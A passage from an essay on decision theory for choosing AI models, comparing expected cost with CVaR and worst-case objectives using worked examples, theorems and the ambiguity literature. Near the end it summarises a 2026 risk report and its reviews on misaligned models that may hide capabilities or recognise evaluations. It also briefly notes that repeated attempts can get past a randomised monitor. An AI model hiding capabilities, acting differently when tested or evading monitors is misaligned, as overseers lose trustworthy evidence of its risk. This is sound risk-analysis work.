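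When two models both meet the condition, each model's CVaR is its expected cost divided by the same α, so the two objectives rank the models in the same order. This holds for any error costs, even if a catastrophe costs a billion times as much as a minor error.

Model A makes errors in about 2% of cases and Model B in about 20%, so both meet the condition when α is above about 20%.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Better model |
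|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.12 | 0.21 | A |
| 50% | 0.24 | 0.42 | A |
| 20% | 0.60 | 1.05 | A |
| 11% | 1.09 | 1.09 | Tie |
| 5% | 2.40 | 1.20 | B |
| 1% | 11.0 | 2.0 | B |

The ranking changes when α is about 11%. For a million cases, the tail then contains 110,000. A's tail includes all of its errors, which cost 120,000. B's tail includes its catastrophe and 109,999 of its minor errors, which together cost 119,999, but leaves out its other 90,001 minor errors. B overtakes A because CVaR no longer counts almost half of B's minor errors, while it counts all of A's errors until α falls to 2%.

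The α at which the ranking changes rises with the cost of a catastrophe, C. It is about 0.02 + 0.000009C, which is 2.9% when C is 1,000 and 11% when C is 10,000. It reaches 20% when C is 20,000, where the expected costs are also equal. Above that cost, both objectives choose B.

The two objectives choose the same model if the one with the higher expected cost makes errors in at most α of cases, however often the other model does. When costs are non-negative, CVaR is never more than E[L]/α, because the formula takes a minimum over thresholds and t = 0 is one of them. The CVaR of the model that is worse on average is then exactly E[L]/α, and the better model's is lower. CVaR can therefore overturn the average's ranking only in favour of a model that makes errors in more than α of cases. A developer who applies CVaR at 1% to systems that make errors in 0.5% of cases is minimising 100 times the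 average cost.

The dual form leads to the same conclusion. At α = 50%, the opponent doubles the probability of every error that either model makes, so A stays ahead. This doesn't help a developer who suspects that only the catastrophe rate is underestimated, because the opponent doubles the probability of minor errors too.

*The Privacy Price of Tail-Risk Learning* uses the identity in the other direction. If zero-loss cases are added to any learning problem until the original cases make up a fraction α of the total, CVaR at α on the enlarged problem equals the average loss on the original one. With 99 zero-loss cases for each original case, minimising CVaR at 1% is the same as minimising average loss on the original cases.

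### Errors that all cost the same

Many tests of classifiers simply count errors. This amounts to using the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, showed that if a classifier gets a share e of cases wrong, its CVaR is

min(1, e/α)

At α = 10%, error rates of 4%, 8%, 15% and 40% give CVaRs of 0.4, 0.8, 1 and 1. Every classifier with an error rate of 10% or more has a CVaR of 1, so CVaR can produce ties, but it never reverses the ordering by error rate.

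Any deterministic classifier (one that always gives the same answer to the same input) that minimises the error rate therefore also minimises CVaR. If the lowest achievable error rate is below α, the two objectives have the same set of best deterministic classifiers.

Hu, Niu and colleagues had already proved a similar result for a large family of DRO methods in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2018). In these methods, the opponent may choose any distribution Q whose f-divergence from the training distribution P is at most δ. An f-divergence measures how far Q is from P by averaging f(dQ/dP) under P, where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For example, f(x) = x log x gives the Kullback-Leibler divergence. CVaR caps every density ratio separately, whereas an f-divergence constraint limits the overall change, so the opponent can make a few large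 changes or many small ones.

Their Theorem 1 assumes the 0-1 loss, an f of this kind and a δ above zero. Under these assumptions, the classifier with the lower error rate also has the lower worst-case error rate, unless both worst-case rates have reached 1. Because the 0-1 loss counts all errors equally, the opponent gains nothing by treating some differently from others, and may as well multiply all their probabilities by the same factor. The worst-case rate then depends only on the ordinary error rate. With the Kullback-Leibler divergence and δ = 0.5, error rates of 5%, 10% and 20% become worst-case rates of about 38%, 50% and 66%. Anyone who compares training settings by worst-case error rate will therefore pick the one with the lowest ordinary error rate.

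Neither result applies to Models A and B at their stated error costs. When a catastrophe counts 10,000 times as much as a minor error, the opponent has good reason to single out the catastrophes.

### Training with a smooth loss

Developers rarely train on the 0-1 loss, because small changes to a model's parameters usually leave its error count unchanged and so don't show how to improve it. They use a smooth substitute such as cross-entropy, which penalises confident errors more than uncertain ones. The costs are then graded, so the two objectives can lead to different models. Hu and colleagues' other two theorems concern whether those models also assign different labels.

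Theorem 2 covers an ideal case in which f is differentiable, the training distribution is fully known, and the model can represent any measurable function. The loss must treat the classes symmetrically and be calibrated, meaning that minimising its average leads to the most probable label for each input. The logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses all qualify. Under these assumptions, a classifier trained against the worst-case distribution predicts the label that is most probable under the original training distribution, for almost every input that the worst-case distribution can produce.

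The proof is by contradiction. If the classifier preferred a less probable label for some input, the opponent must have put extra weight on that label. But the classifier's loss is lower for the label it prefers, so the opponent could increase the loss by moving weight back to the more probable label.

Theorem 3 allows for finite data and limited models, including deep networks. It assumes that the loss is differentiable and that the model outputs a single number, which varies smoothly enough with the parameters for gradient-based training. Any point to which robust training converges is then also a point to which ERM with a steeper loss could converge. A steeper loss is more sensitive to large errors. For example, the exponential loss is steeper than the logistic loss. If the original loss is convex, calibrated and dependent only on how strongly the model favours the correct class, the steeper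 loss is usually calibrated too. Robust training then targets the same labels as ordinary training, but may produce a different classifier when data is limited.

Theorem 2 does not cover CVaR, because CVaR's cap corresponds to an f that jumps from zero to infinity at 1/α and so is not differentiable. The earlier classifier with a logarithmic penalty shows what can happen when the true probabilities are 80% and 20% for every input. The opponent can raise the less likely label's probability to as much as 0.2/α, and the classifier's best response is to report the most even split that the opponent can reach. At α = 50% it reports 60% and 40%, which still favours the more likely label, but at α = 40% or below it reports 50% for each label and no longer favours either.

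Löhr and colleagues give a general condition for this kind of distortion. They consider penalties whose average is minimised only by reporting honest probabilities. Under some regularity conditions, the CVaR-optimal report differs from the honest one whenever the honest report would put the penalty above the threshold for some labels but not for others. If the honest report keeps the penalty below the threshold for every label, it remains optimal.

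A distorted probability can change a decision even when the most likely label stays the same. Suppose the 20% label means "harmful", a false alarm costs 3 and a miss costs 7. By Elkan's formula, the monitor should flag an action when the probability of harm is at least 30%. It would let the action through at the true probability of 20%, but flag it at the 40% reported by the CVaR-trained model.

Hu and colleagues tested robust training on eight classification datasets, using linear models, cross-entropy and the Kullback-Leibler divergence with δ = 0.5. Robust training had a higher error rate than ERM on all eight, though on one the gap was only 0.1 percentage points. The error rate rose from 10.0% to 11.5% on handwritten digits and from 25.2% to 30.8% on satellite images. Theorem 1 implies that robust training's worst-case error rates were no better than ERM's. It probably made more errors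 because it gives extra weight to outliers, which can include mislabelled examples. Robust training did achieve the best worst-case cross-entropy, which was the training loss, but the classifiers were judged by their error rate. Hu and colleagues proposed restricting the set of shifts that training guards against.

### Models that answer at random

Zhai and colleagues found that randomised classifiers are an exception to their result for the 0-1 loss. If five classifiers are each 90% accurate and at least four of them are right on every case, each one alone has a CVaR of 1 at α = 10%, because its errors make up the entire worst 10% of cases. Choosing one of the five at random for each case keeps average accuracy at 90%, but no case has more than a one in five chance of a wrong answer, so CVaR falls to 0.2. They also proved that a randomised classifier never has a higher CVaR than a deterministic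 one with the same average accuracy.

The improvement depends on averaging over the random choice first, so that each case's cost is its probability of error. The system still answered 10% of cases wrongly, and the CVaR of the actual outcomes is still 1. Averaging first makes sense when the aim is fairness, because randomising spreads the risk of error over more people. It is harder to defend when a single error is a catastrophe, because randomising doesn't change the expected number of catastrophes.

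Zhai and colleagues tested the idea by training up to 100 classifiers per dataset, each concentrating on examples that earlier ones had misclassified, and then choosing how often to use each. On four datasets, the mixtures had much lower CVaR than a single ERM model when the tail fraction was small. When it was large, the method put almost all its weight on the ERM model. The researchers warn that people can exploit a randomised system by trying repeatedly, for example by resubmitting a credit card application until it succeeds. If each attempt independently has a one in five chance of getting past a monitor, the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 67%.

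Language models usually choose their answers at random too. Davis (2025) showed in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* that when rewards depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, several popular training algorithms maximise an increasing function of the probability of answering a given prompt correctly. The choice of function does not affect which policy is best for a single prompt, but it can affect which is best across several prompts. Suppose one policy answers two prompts correctly 90% and 50% of the time, and another 70% and 68%. The first has the higher average probability (70% against 69%), but the second has the higher average log probability.

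The two objectives can choose different models in more cases when rewards are graded rather than simply right or wrong. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback that maximises the average reward over the worst fraction α of the responses a model might give to each prompt. If the objective had no other terms, that average would depend only on the probability of a wrong response under right-or-wrong rewards, but graded rewards make it also depend on how bad the poor responses are.

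### Models that fit every training example

A sufficiently flexible network can fit its training data perfectly. If its loss is zero on every example, the average loss and the CVaR at every α are also zero, and no reweighting can raise them. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) cites a 2014 result by Wen, Yu and Greiner that establishes this for convex losses and adversarial reweighting. The model then minimizes both objectives on the training data, even if it would perform badly on rare cases absent from that data.

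*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) studied this using a relative of CVaR in which the opponent may reweight only whole groups of examples. The three tasks were telling waterbirds from landbirds in photographs where the background usually matched the bird, identifying blond hair in celebrity photographs, and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The table gives each model's test accuracy on its worst group.

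| Task and training | Average loss | Worst-group loss |
|---|---|---|
| Birds, standard training | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Hair colour, standard training | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Sentence pairs, standard training | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Birds, strong penalty on large weights | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Hair colour, strong penalty on large weights | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Sentence pairs, early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, both kinds of model fitted the training data almost perfectly, and the objective made little difference on two of the three tasks. The objective mattered much more when a strong penalty or early stopping prevented a perfect fit. The networks then made some training errors, and the objective affected which ones. On the hair colour task, under the strong penalty, worst-group training raised accuracy on the worst group by 49 percentage points and lowered average accuracy by 2.3 points.

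In practice, cross-entropy approaches zero without reaching it, so the weights could still affect which of the many well-fitting models training moves toward. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) examines this for methods that keep changing the weights on training examples. It starts with linear models trained on squared loss, with more parameters than examples and linearly independent inputs. Each update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. From a given starting point, only one model reachable this way fits every example, so if the training error falls to zero, training ends at that model whatever the weights were.

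Zhai and colleagues extended the result to very wide neural networks, assuming a small learning rate and weights that settle at a positive value for every example. Under those conditions, the difference between the reweighted network's predictions and the ERM network's approaches zero as width grows. CVaR may not satisfy the condition on weights, because it gives no weight to examples whose loss is below its threshold. They also found that regularisation makes little difference unless it is strong enough to worsen the fit to the training data considerably.

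Weights can still matter before training finishes. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, trained a small network on four types of handwritten digit, two with 100 examples each and two with 10 each. Under the standard loss, the network distinguished the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With extra weight on the rare digits, it had made balanced progress on all four by step 70. The choice of loss would therefore matter to someone who stopped at step 100, but much less to someone who trained until the network fitted all the examples. Weighting also affects larger models less than smaller ones, according to earlier studies reviewed in *Thumb on the Scale* (2025).

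No deterministic model can fit the data perfectly if identical inputs appear with different labels. Some loss then remains, and the choice of objective can affect how it is distributed across examples.

### What a disagreement requires

Expected cost and CVaR can rank two deterministic models in opposite orders only if three conditions hold. Errors must differ in cost, the model with the higher expected cost must make errors in more than α of cases, and each model must be more likely than the other to exceed some cost level. The third condition is needed because if one model is no more likely than the other to exceed any given cost, neither objective can rank it worse, at any tail fraction. Models A and B meet this condition, since A is less likely to make an error but more likely to cause a catastrophe.

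Suppose a third model had A's rate of minor errors and B's rate of catastrophes. Its expected cost would be 0.03, below A's 0.12 and B's 0.21. CVaR at α = 50% would also rank it first. At α = 1%, however, its CVaR would be 2.0, the same as B's, because B's extra minor errors again fall outside the tail. A developer who used only CVaR at 1% would have no reason to prefer the third model to B, although B makes 180,000 more minor errors per million cases and prevents no additional catastrophes.

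## Does uncertainty about error probabilities call for a worst-case objective?

No developer knows the exact catastrophe rates of Models A and B, and CVaR can be read as a hedge against this uncertainty. Defenders of expected cost agree that the rates are uncertain, but they reply that doubt about a probability is a reason to revise the probability, which does not require a new objective.

### Why only the mean matters

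If the true catastrophe rates of both models are k times the estimates, the expected cost per case is 0.02 + 0.10k for A and 0.20 + 0.01k for B. These are equal at k = 2, so B is better if catastrophes are more than twice as probable as estimated.

A developer who doesn't know k can average expected cost over its possible values. Expected cost is linear in k, so using the average k gives the same result. If the developer assigns 90% probability to the estimates and 10% to rates twenty times higher, the average k is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. At that value, A's expected cost is 0.31 and B's is 0.23, so the developer picks B without any aversion to risk or ambiguity. The choice is the same for any probability above about 5% on the higher rates.

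Uncertainty that looks balanced can also raise the mean. If an estimate is equally likely to be ten times too low or ten times too high, the mean of k, the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, is (10 + 0.1)/2, or about 5. If the logarithm of k is normally distributed around zero, the mean of k exceeds 2 when one standard deviation is more than a factor of about 3.2. A best guess in the middle of a wide range is therefore often too low to use as the probability in an expected-cost calculation.

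The spread of k still affects whether to test further before choosing. The developer with the 90% and 10% beliefs expects B to cost 0.229. If they could first learn which rates were right, they would choose A under one set of rates and B under the other, at an average cost of 0.148. Over a million cases the difference is 81,000, about the cost of eight catastrophes, so a conclusive test would be worth up to that much.

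### When the calculation itself may be wrong

For very small probabilities, most of the mean can come from the chance that someone has made a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure is the probability if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for a sound argument, the probability a reader needs is

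P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

Suppose the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and that, if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The second term is then one in a million, and P(X) is about a thousand times the report's figure.

Ord and his co-authors collected evidence on how common flaws are in research and calculations. One statistical model of the biomedical literature implied that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all were as closely scrutinized as those in top journals. Studies of hospital drug charts imply dose errors in about 1–2% of cases, even though lives depend on the arithmetic. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors. A sound risk estimate requires an adequate background theory, an adequate model of the particular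 situation, and correct calculations. If each is 99% reliable, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 3%.

Ord and colleagues agree that, for a moderate estimate, a flaw could just as well mean that the true probability is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. They also consider the objection that such doubt never ends, since any further argument may be flawed too. They answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that every argument has failed, and that the remaining doubt is acceptable once it is small compared with the stakes.

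The correction doesn't always favour the model with fewer catastrophes. Suppose developers drew both models' rates from the same tests, the reasoning from those tests has a 1% chance of being flawed, and either model would cause a catastrophe in 1 in 1,000 cases if it were. This adds about 1 in 100,000 to both rates. A's rate doubles and B's rises elevenfold, but A's expected cost is still 0.09 lower, at 0.22 against B's 0.31. The gap stays the same because the mistake adds equal risk to both models, whereas one that multiplied both rates by more than 2 would favour B. CVaR assumes that mistakes multiply the rates, because the opponent in its dual form can only scale the probabilities it starts with.

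These calculations use invented numbers for the chance of a flaw. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that risk management commonly has to use imprecise and contested probabilities, and that nobody can avoid them when doing nothing is itself one of the options. It gives the example of the engineers who had no large statistical trials to draw on when they warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. On this view, a developer who must deploy A, B or neither has to put some number on k, even though an invented number may seem no better than none.

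### Ellsberg's urn

The main case against doing so comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, and each bet pays as follows.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $0 |
| Blue | $0 | $10 | $0 |
| Red or yellow | $10 | $0 | $10 |
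| Blue or yellow | $0 | $10 | $10 |

Many people prefer the bet on red to the bet on blue, and "blue or yellow" to "red or yellow". Both times they choose the bet whose odds they know. But the first preference implies that red is more probable than blue, and the second implies that blue is more probable than red, so nobody who averages over the possible contents of the urn can have both. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) describe ambiguity as ubiquitous in the real world, and note that such choices conflict with the idea that subjective probabilities can represent people's beliefs.

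The choices also violate the sure-thing principle, an axiom Leonard Savage used in 1954 to extend von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to cases where the probabilities are not given. Savage derived both the utilities and the probabilities from a person's preferences. Under the principle, if two options give the same result in some event, changing that shared result should not affect which is better. The last two bets are the first two with $10 added if the ball is yellow, so the preference should not reverse.

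Experiments have generally confirmed Ellsberg's prediction for bets that pay money. Results for losses are more mixed, and in some studies most people preferred the ambiguous option. Error costs are losses, so a developer cannot assume that a worst-case objective matches most people's attitudes to them, whether or not such an objective would be rational.

### Maxmin expected utility

In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave a theory that permits Ellsberg's choices. In it, a person has a set of probability distributions instead of one, values each option by its lowest expected utility over the set, and chooses the option with the highest value. In the urn, the probability of red is 1/3 and the probability of blue can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The worst-case values of the four bets, in the order of the table, are $3.33, $0, $3.33 and $6.67, which reproduces both preferences.

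Their axioms keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, exclude the case where a person is indifferent between everything, and require that an option at least as good whatever the facts turn out to be should rank at least as high. The other two axioms concern mixtures:

- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same third option preserves their ranking if the third option's value does not depend on the unknown facts.
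- Uncertainty aversion: if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either.

Mixing can help, as the bets on blue and on yellow show. Each has a worst-case value of zero, but choosing between them with a fair coin gives a chance of winning of half of 2/3, or 1/3, whatever the urn contains. This is as good as the bet on red. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfy their axioms exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of distributions represent them in this way.

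DRO follows this rule with costs in place of utilities, and CVaR is a special case. The theory gives the hedge reading an axiomatic basis and removes one of the problems with the independence axiom. Adding a coin toss made CVaR at one half switch from a sure cost of 4 to an even chance of 7 or 0, because the opponent could change the coin's odds too. If the coin is known to be fair and the opponent can distort only the gamble's odds, mixing halves the values of 4 and 7 to 2 and 3.5, so their order stays the same.

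The theory doesn't specify which distributions belong in the set. A developer who is sure of the minor-error rates, but thinks the catastrophe rates could be up to twenty times the estimates, has a much smaller set than the one implied by CVaR at 1%. The worst-case costs are then 2.02 for A and 0.40 for B. A worst-case objective would select B whenever the upper limit was more than twice the estimates, however improbable that limit was. If the developer gave the twentyfold rates a 1% probability and the estimates the other 99%, the mean factor would be 1.19 and the expected costs would be 0.14 for A and 0.21 for B, so averaging would select A. The two approaches differ most when, as here, a bad possibility is plausible enough to include in the set but too improbable to change the mean much.

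### A middle position

Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji proposed the smooth ambiguity model in 2005 as an intermediate between averaging over the candidate distributions and assuming the worst one. The person assigns a probability to each distribution, calculates an option's expected cost under each, applies a function φ to those expected costs, and averages the results. If φ is a straight line, the result is ordinary expected cost. If φ curves upwards, distributions under which the option does badly get more weight than their probabilities alone would give them.

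One choice is φ(c) = e^(θc), where a larger θ means more aversion to ambiguity. The table shows the results, converted back to units of cost, for the developer who assigns 99% probability to the estimates and 1% to catastrophe rates twenty times higher.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 0.14 | 0.21 | A |
| Smooth, θ = 1 | 0.18 | 0.21 | A |
| Smooth, θ = 2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | B |
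| Worst case | 2.02 | 0.40 | B |

As θ grows, the smooth rule approaches the worst case. Unlike the maxmin rule, it responds to how probable the bad rates are. Defenders of expected utility can also attack it more easily, because a developer who has assigned 1% to the higher rates can already compute a mean, and the curve in φ adds caution beyond that. Maxmin's supporters can say that they have no such probability to use.

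### One formula, two motives

Ambiguity and risk aversion can be impossible to tell apart from the outside. The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, who brought methods from robust control engineering into economics, built much of their work on an identity between the two:

(1/θ) ln E_P[e^(θL)] = the largest value over Q of { E_Q[L] − D(Q‖P)/θ }

The left side describes someone who trusts the distribution P but is averse to risk, because the exponential gives large losses more weight. The right side describes someone who is neutral about risk but fears that P is wrong. An opponent picks another distribution Q to raise the expected loss, subject to a penalty that depends on D(Q‖P), the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Q from P.

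To see why the sides are equal, let Q* be the distribution obtained by multiplying each outcome's probability by e^(θL) and rescaling the results to add up to 1. By the definition of the divergence, the expression in braces equals the left side minus D(Q‖Q*)/θ. A divergence is never negative and is zero when the two distributions match, so the opponent's best choice is Q*, which makes the expression equal to the left side.

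The exponential cost of harm used earlier to express caution within expected utility is an example, with θ = 0.1. For an even chance of a harm of 7 or 0, the left side equals 4.10. On the other interpretation, the opponent raises the chance of a harm of 7 from 50% to 67%, which makes the expected harm 4.68. Subtracting the charge of 0.58 again gives 4.10. A developer who follows this rule makes the same choices in either case, so observing those choices would not reveal the developer's motive.

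Choices between known and estimated odds can distinguish risk aversion from fear that the model is wrong. Someone averse to risk treats a fair coin and an estimated 50% chance alike, while someone who fears a wrong model is cautious only about the estimate. A training run on one dataset contains no such comparison, because the algorithm treats all the frequencies in the data the same way. Designers who use a tail objective therefore have to say whether they are hedging against a wrong model or expressing an attitude to risk, because readers can't tell from the code.

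### Who picks the weights?

There is a further equivalence, between worst-case training and ordinary averaging. Suppose the loss is convex in the model's parameters, meaning that a model halfway between two others never has a higher loss than the average of theirs. Suppose also that the permitted parameters and the permitted distributions each form a convex set, and that certain technical conditions hold. The minimax theorem then gives

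min over models of max over Q of E_Q[L] = max over Q of min over models of E_Q[L]

The distribution that achieves the maximum on the right is called least favourable because even the best model for it has a high expected cost. The worst-case solution also minimises expected cost under that single distribution.

In the earlier example, CVaR at 50% taught a classifier to report 60% and 40%. That split is also the least favourable distribution. A developer who resampled the data to match it and minimised the ordinary average penalty would get the same classifier.

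The equivalence can fail without convexity. Suppose three models have the following costs in two scenarios, and the developer doesn't know which scenario will occur.

| Model | Scenario 1 | Scenario 2 |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 0 |
| Z | 6 | 6 |

Z has the lowest worst-case cost, but it never has the lowest expected cost, whatever the probabilities of the scenarios, because either X or Y always has an expected cost of 5 or less. If the developer may choose between X and Y at random, choosing each with probability one half gives an expected cost of 5 in both scenarios, so Z is no longer the best choice under the worst-case rule either. The theorem is only a guide for deep networks, because their losses are not convex and developers usually deploy one deterministic model.

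Where the theorem applies, the tail-trained model is the best model for someone who believes the least favourable distribution, so an advocate of expected cost cannot object that it is wrong under every belief. The dispute is then about whether an analyst should choose the weights from evidence or let an adversary choose them from a permitted set. The adversary's weights depend on the losses, so revising the cost of a catastrophe could change the least favourable distribution even if nobody had learned anything new about how often catastrophes happen.

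### Is aversion to ambiguity rational?

This is Al-Najjar and Weinstein's central complaint in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity* (2008). They hold that beliefs should change only in response to facts, and they show what happens to someone with Ellsberg's preferences when information arrives in stages.

In one example, which also works with the 90-ball urn, a person can pay a fee before the draw so that a yellow ball will pay $10 instead of nothing. They then learn whether the ball is yellow. If it isn't, they bet on red or blue. At a fee of $3, a worst-case reasoner pays and plans to bet on blue, because "blue or yellow" is worth $6.67 − $3 = $3.67, compared with $3.33 for declining and betting on red. At a fee of $4, they decline and bet on red. So if they keep to their plans, their choice between red and blue depends on whether they paid the fee, even though it no longer affects what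 either bet pays.

Someone who reconsiders after the news avoids this problem, but will abandon the plan to bet on blue if they learn that the ball is not yellow. The probability of blue then lies between 0 and 2/3 and that of red between 1/3 and 1, so red has the better worst case. They may end up holding "red or yellow" after paying a small fee for the right to choose, when they could have had the same bet for free. A person who foresees the change of mind would pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow. CVaR led to the same refusal of free information in the two-step coin example. Another proposed solution discards the distributions that would upset the original plan, but Al-Najjar and Weinstein point out that the person's beliefs after the same news then depend on what they had planned.

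One explanation of Ellsberg's choices is that people apply a sensible habit in the wrong place. Outside the laboratory, someone offering a bet with hidden odds may have rigged them, so it is wise to be wary, but in the experiment nobody has rigged the urn. A useful test for AI systems is therefore whether an opponent is selecting the errors. People looking for inputs that get past a monitor choose among its weaknesses, and an ordinary expected-cost calculation that accounted for this would put high probability on the costly cases. When errors come from faulty sensors or unusual weather, nobody is selecting them for their cost.

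Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2009), in *Is It Always Rational to Satisfy Savage's Axioms?*, reply that consistency is only one part of rationality. They imagine a talk entitled "Cydophines and Abordites". A listener who knows neither word could assign a 72.3% probability to the claim that all cydophines are abordites and satisfy all of Savage's axioms, but would have no reason for choosing that number. Choosing 50% instead doesn't solve the problem, because the probability then depends on how one divides up the possibilities. Someone who is certain that smoking is harmless can also be consistent and still be irrational.

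In their more practical example, a public health official must decide whether to add a vaccine to the standard set for newborn babies. The vaccine will prevent some deaths and cause others, and nobody knows the rates. Gilboa and his co-authors think it would be irrational to pick probabilities arbitrarily and act on them. The official could instead follow a default, such as established practice, or use the maxmin rule, which picks the option with the best worst case. They concede that defaults favour the status quo and that the maxmin rule violates the sure-thing principle. They think some situations may have no perfectly rational choice.

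They also doubt that the sure-thing principle is equally compelling everywhere. In the single urn, the principle relies on whether the ball is yellow, which anyone can check. In another of Ellsberg's experiments, a person bets on one of two urns, one with known contents and one without. Applying the principle there requires describing combined draws from both urns, although only one draw will happen. The person is offered four bets, but Savage's theory requires a ranking of 16. Choosing between policies raises the same problem, because nobody observes the results of the policy not chosen. Developers can sometimes observe both results by running two classifiers on the same recorded inputs and comparing every answer, but they cannot do this when a system's actions change what happens next.

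In their *Rejoinder* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein credit the ambiguity theorists with exposing real weaknesses, and accept that Bayesian method doesn't explain what makes beliefs reasonable. So each side has found a gap in the other's theory. But for a developer choosing between A and B, the missing prior is often less of an obstacle than the vaccine example suggests, because the developer only has to judge whether the mean of k is above or below 2. Someone who would refuse to state a probability to one decimal place may still be quite sure which side of 2 the mean is on.

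The charge of arbitrariness also applies to CVaR as developers use it. α sets a limit on how wrong the data may be, and moving it from 1% to 20% changes the choice from B to A. Unless evidence supports the limit, the developer has replaced an arbitrary probability with an arbitrary α. The sample size or expected changes in use could provide that evidence. The maxmin argument supports a worst case over distributions that the evidence leaves open, but it is a much weaker defence of a default α.

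### When the test might not detect the risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows how hard it can be to supply either a mean or a limit. It judged the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to be low, arguing in part that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Its listed limitations include that models may recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes, and that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

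METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the report in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with it as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had less faith in the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

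In Ord and colleagues' terms, a rating of "low" is the answer if the argument is sound, and the reviewers doubted whether an unsound argument would have failed visibly. That doubt makes a "low" rating weaker evidence that the risk is low. In an invented example, a reader initially gives a 10% chance to the risk being high, and the assessment rates low risks "low" 95% of the time. If it also rates 10% of high risks "low", a "low" rating reduces the reader's 10% to 1.2%. If it rates 50% of high risks "low", the reader's 10% falls only to 5.5%.

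An expected-cost calculation can use the 5.5% as easily as the 1.2%, provided someone can estimate how often the method misses a high risk. To measure this miss rate directly, evaluators would need models already known to be dangerous in the relevant way. They can use deliberately engineered examples instead, but these may be easier to detect than misalignment that arises by accident. Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler had this kind of ignorance in mind. Jurkovic and colleagues responded to it much as Gilboa and his coauthors would recommend, by reporting their best guess separately from their confidence in it.

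Under both theories, better evidence would be very valuable here, as long as whoever receives it can still change the decision. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, drew on extensive non-public data about a different threat, AI speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risks were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

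## Does a tail objective help when data are scarce?

A developer's probabilities can be wrong because the tests were run in the wrong conditions or because there were too few of them. More tests of the same kind reduce only the second problem, sampling error, which is the chance difference between a limited sample and the distribution it comes from. Suppose for now that all the data come from the distribution the model will be used on, so that sampling error is the only problem.

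### The optimiser's curse

Sampling error does more damage when a developer uses the same data to choose a model and to estimate its cost. Suppose ten models all have Model A's true error rates, and the developer tests each on its own 100,000 cases. Each model causes one catastrophe on average but has a 37% chance of causing none, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten causes none. Minimising average cost then selects a model that caused no catastrophes in testing, and its estimated expected cost is 0.02 when the true value is 0.12. Minimising CVaR at 1% also selects such a model, and its estimated CVaR is 1.0 when the true value is 11.0.

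*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this happens even when every estimate is unbiased, meaning right on average. In its simplest example, three options have the same true value, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The true value of the option with the highest estimate is then 0.85 below that estimate on average. The shortfall is smaller when the options differ in true value, because the option with the highest estimate is then more often the best one. With true values one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54, and the chance of picking the best option is 73%. The original paper gave 0.22 for that case because of a simulation error, which *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) fixed.

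ERM selects in the same way among a model's possible parameter settings. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) shows that the chosen parameters' average training loss tends to be below their true expected cost, and relates this to overfitting.

An overoptimistic estimate doesn't necessarily mean a bad choice. With ten equally good models, the developer lost nothing by choosing the one with the luckiest record. *Valuing Winners* (2026), which concerns randomised experiments, makes this distinction precise using regret, the difference between the best available result and the result of the chosen option. Regret depends on which option was chosen, not on its estimate.

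Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian shrinkage, which they describe as "disciplined skepticism". The developer first states a prior, a distribution of true costs that seems plausible before testing, and then moves each estimate towards the prior mean:

adjusted cost = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior mean, where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here the true costs under the prior and the errors in the estimates are normally distributed, with standard deviations τ and σ respectively. Suppose the prior mean is 0.20 and τ is 0.05. One model has an estimated cost of 0.10 from a small test with σ = 0.10, and another has 0.14 from a large test with σ = 0.02. The adjusted costs are 0.18 and 0.15, so the second model is the better choice. If both tests had been the same size, shrinkage would have raised both estimates without changing their order.

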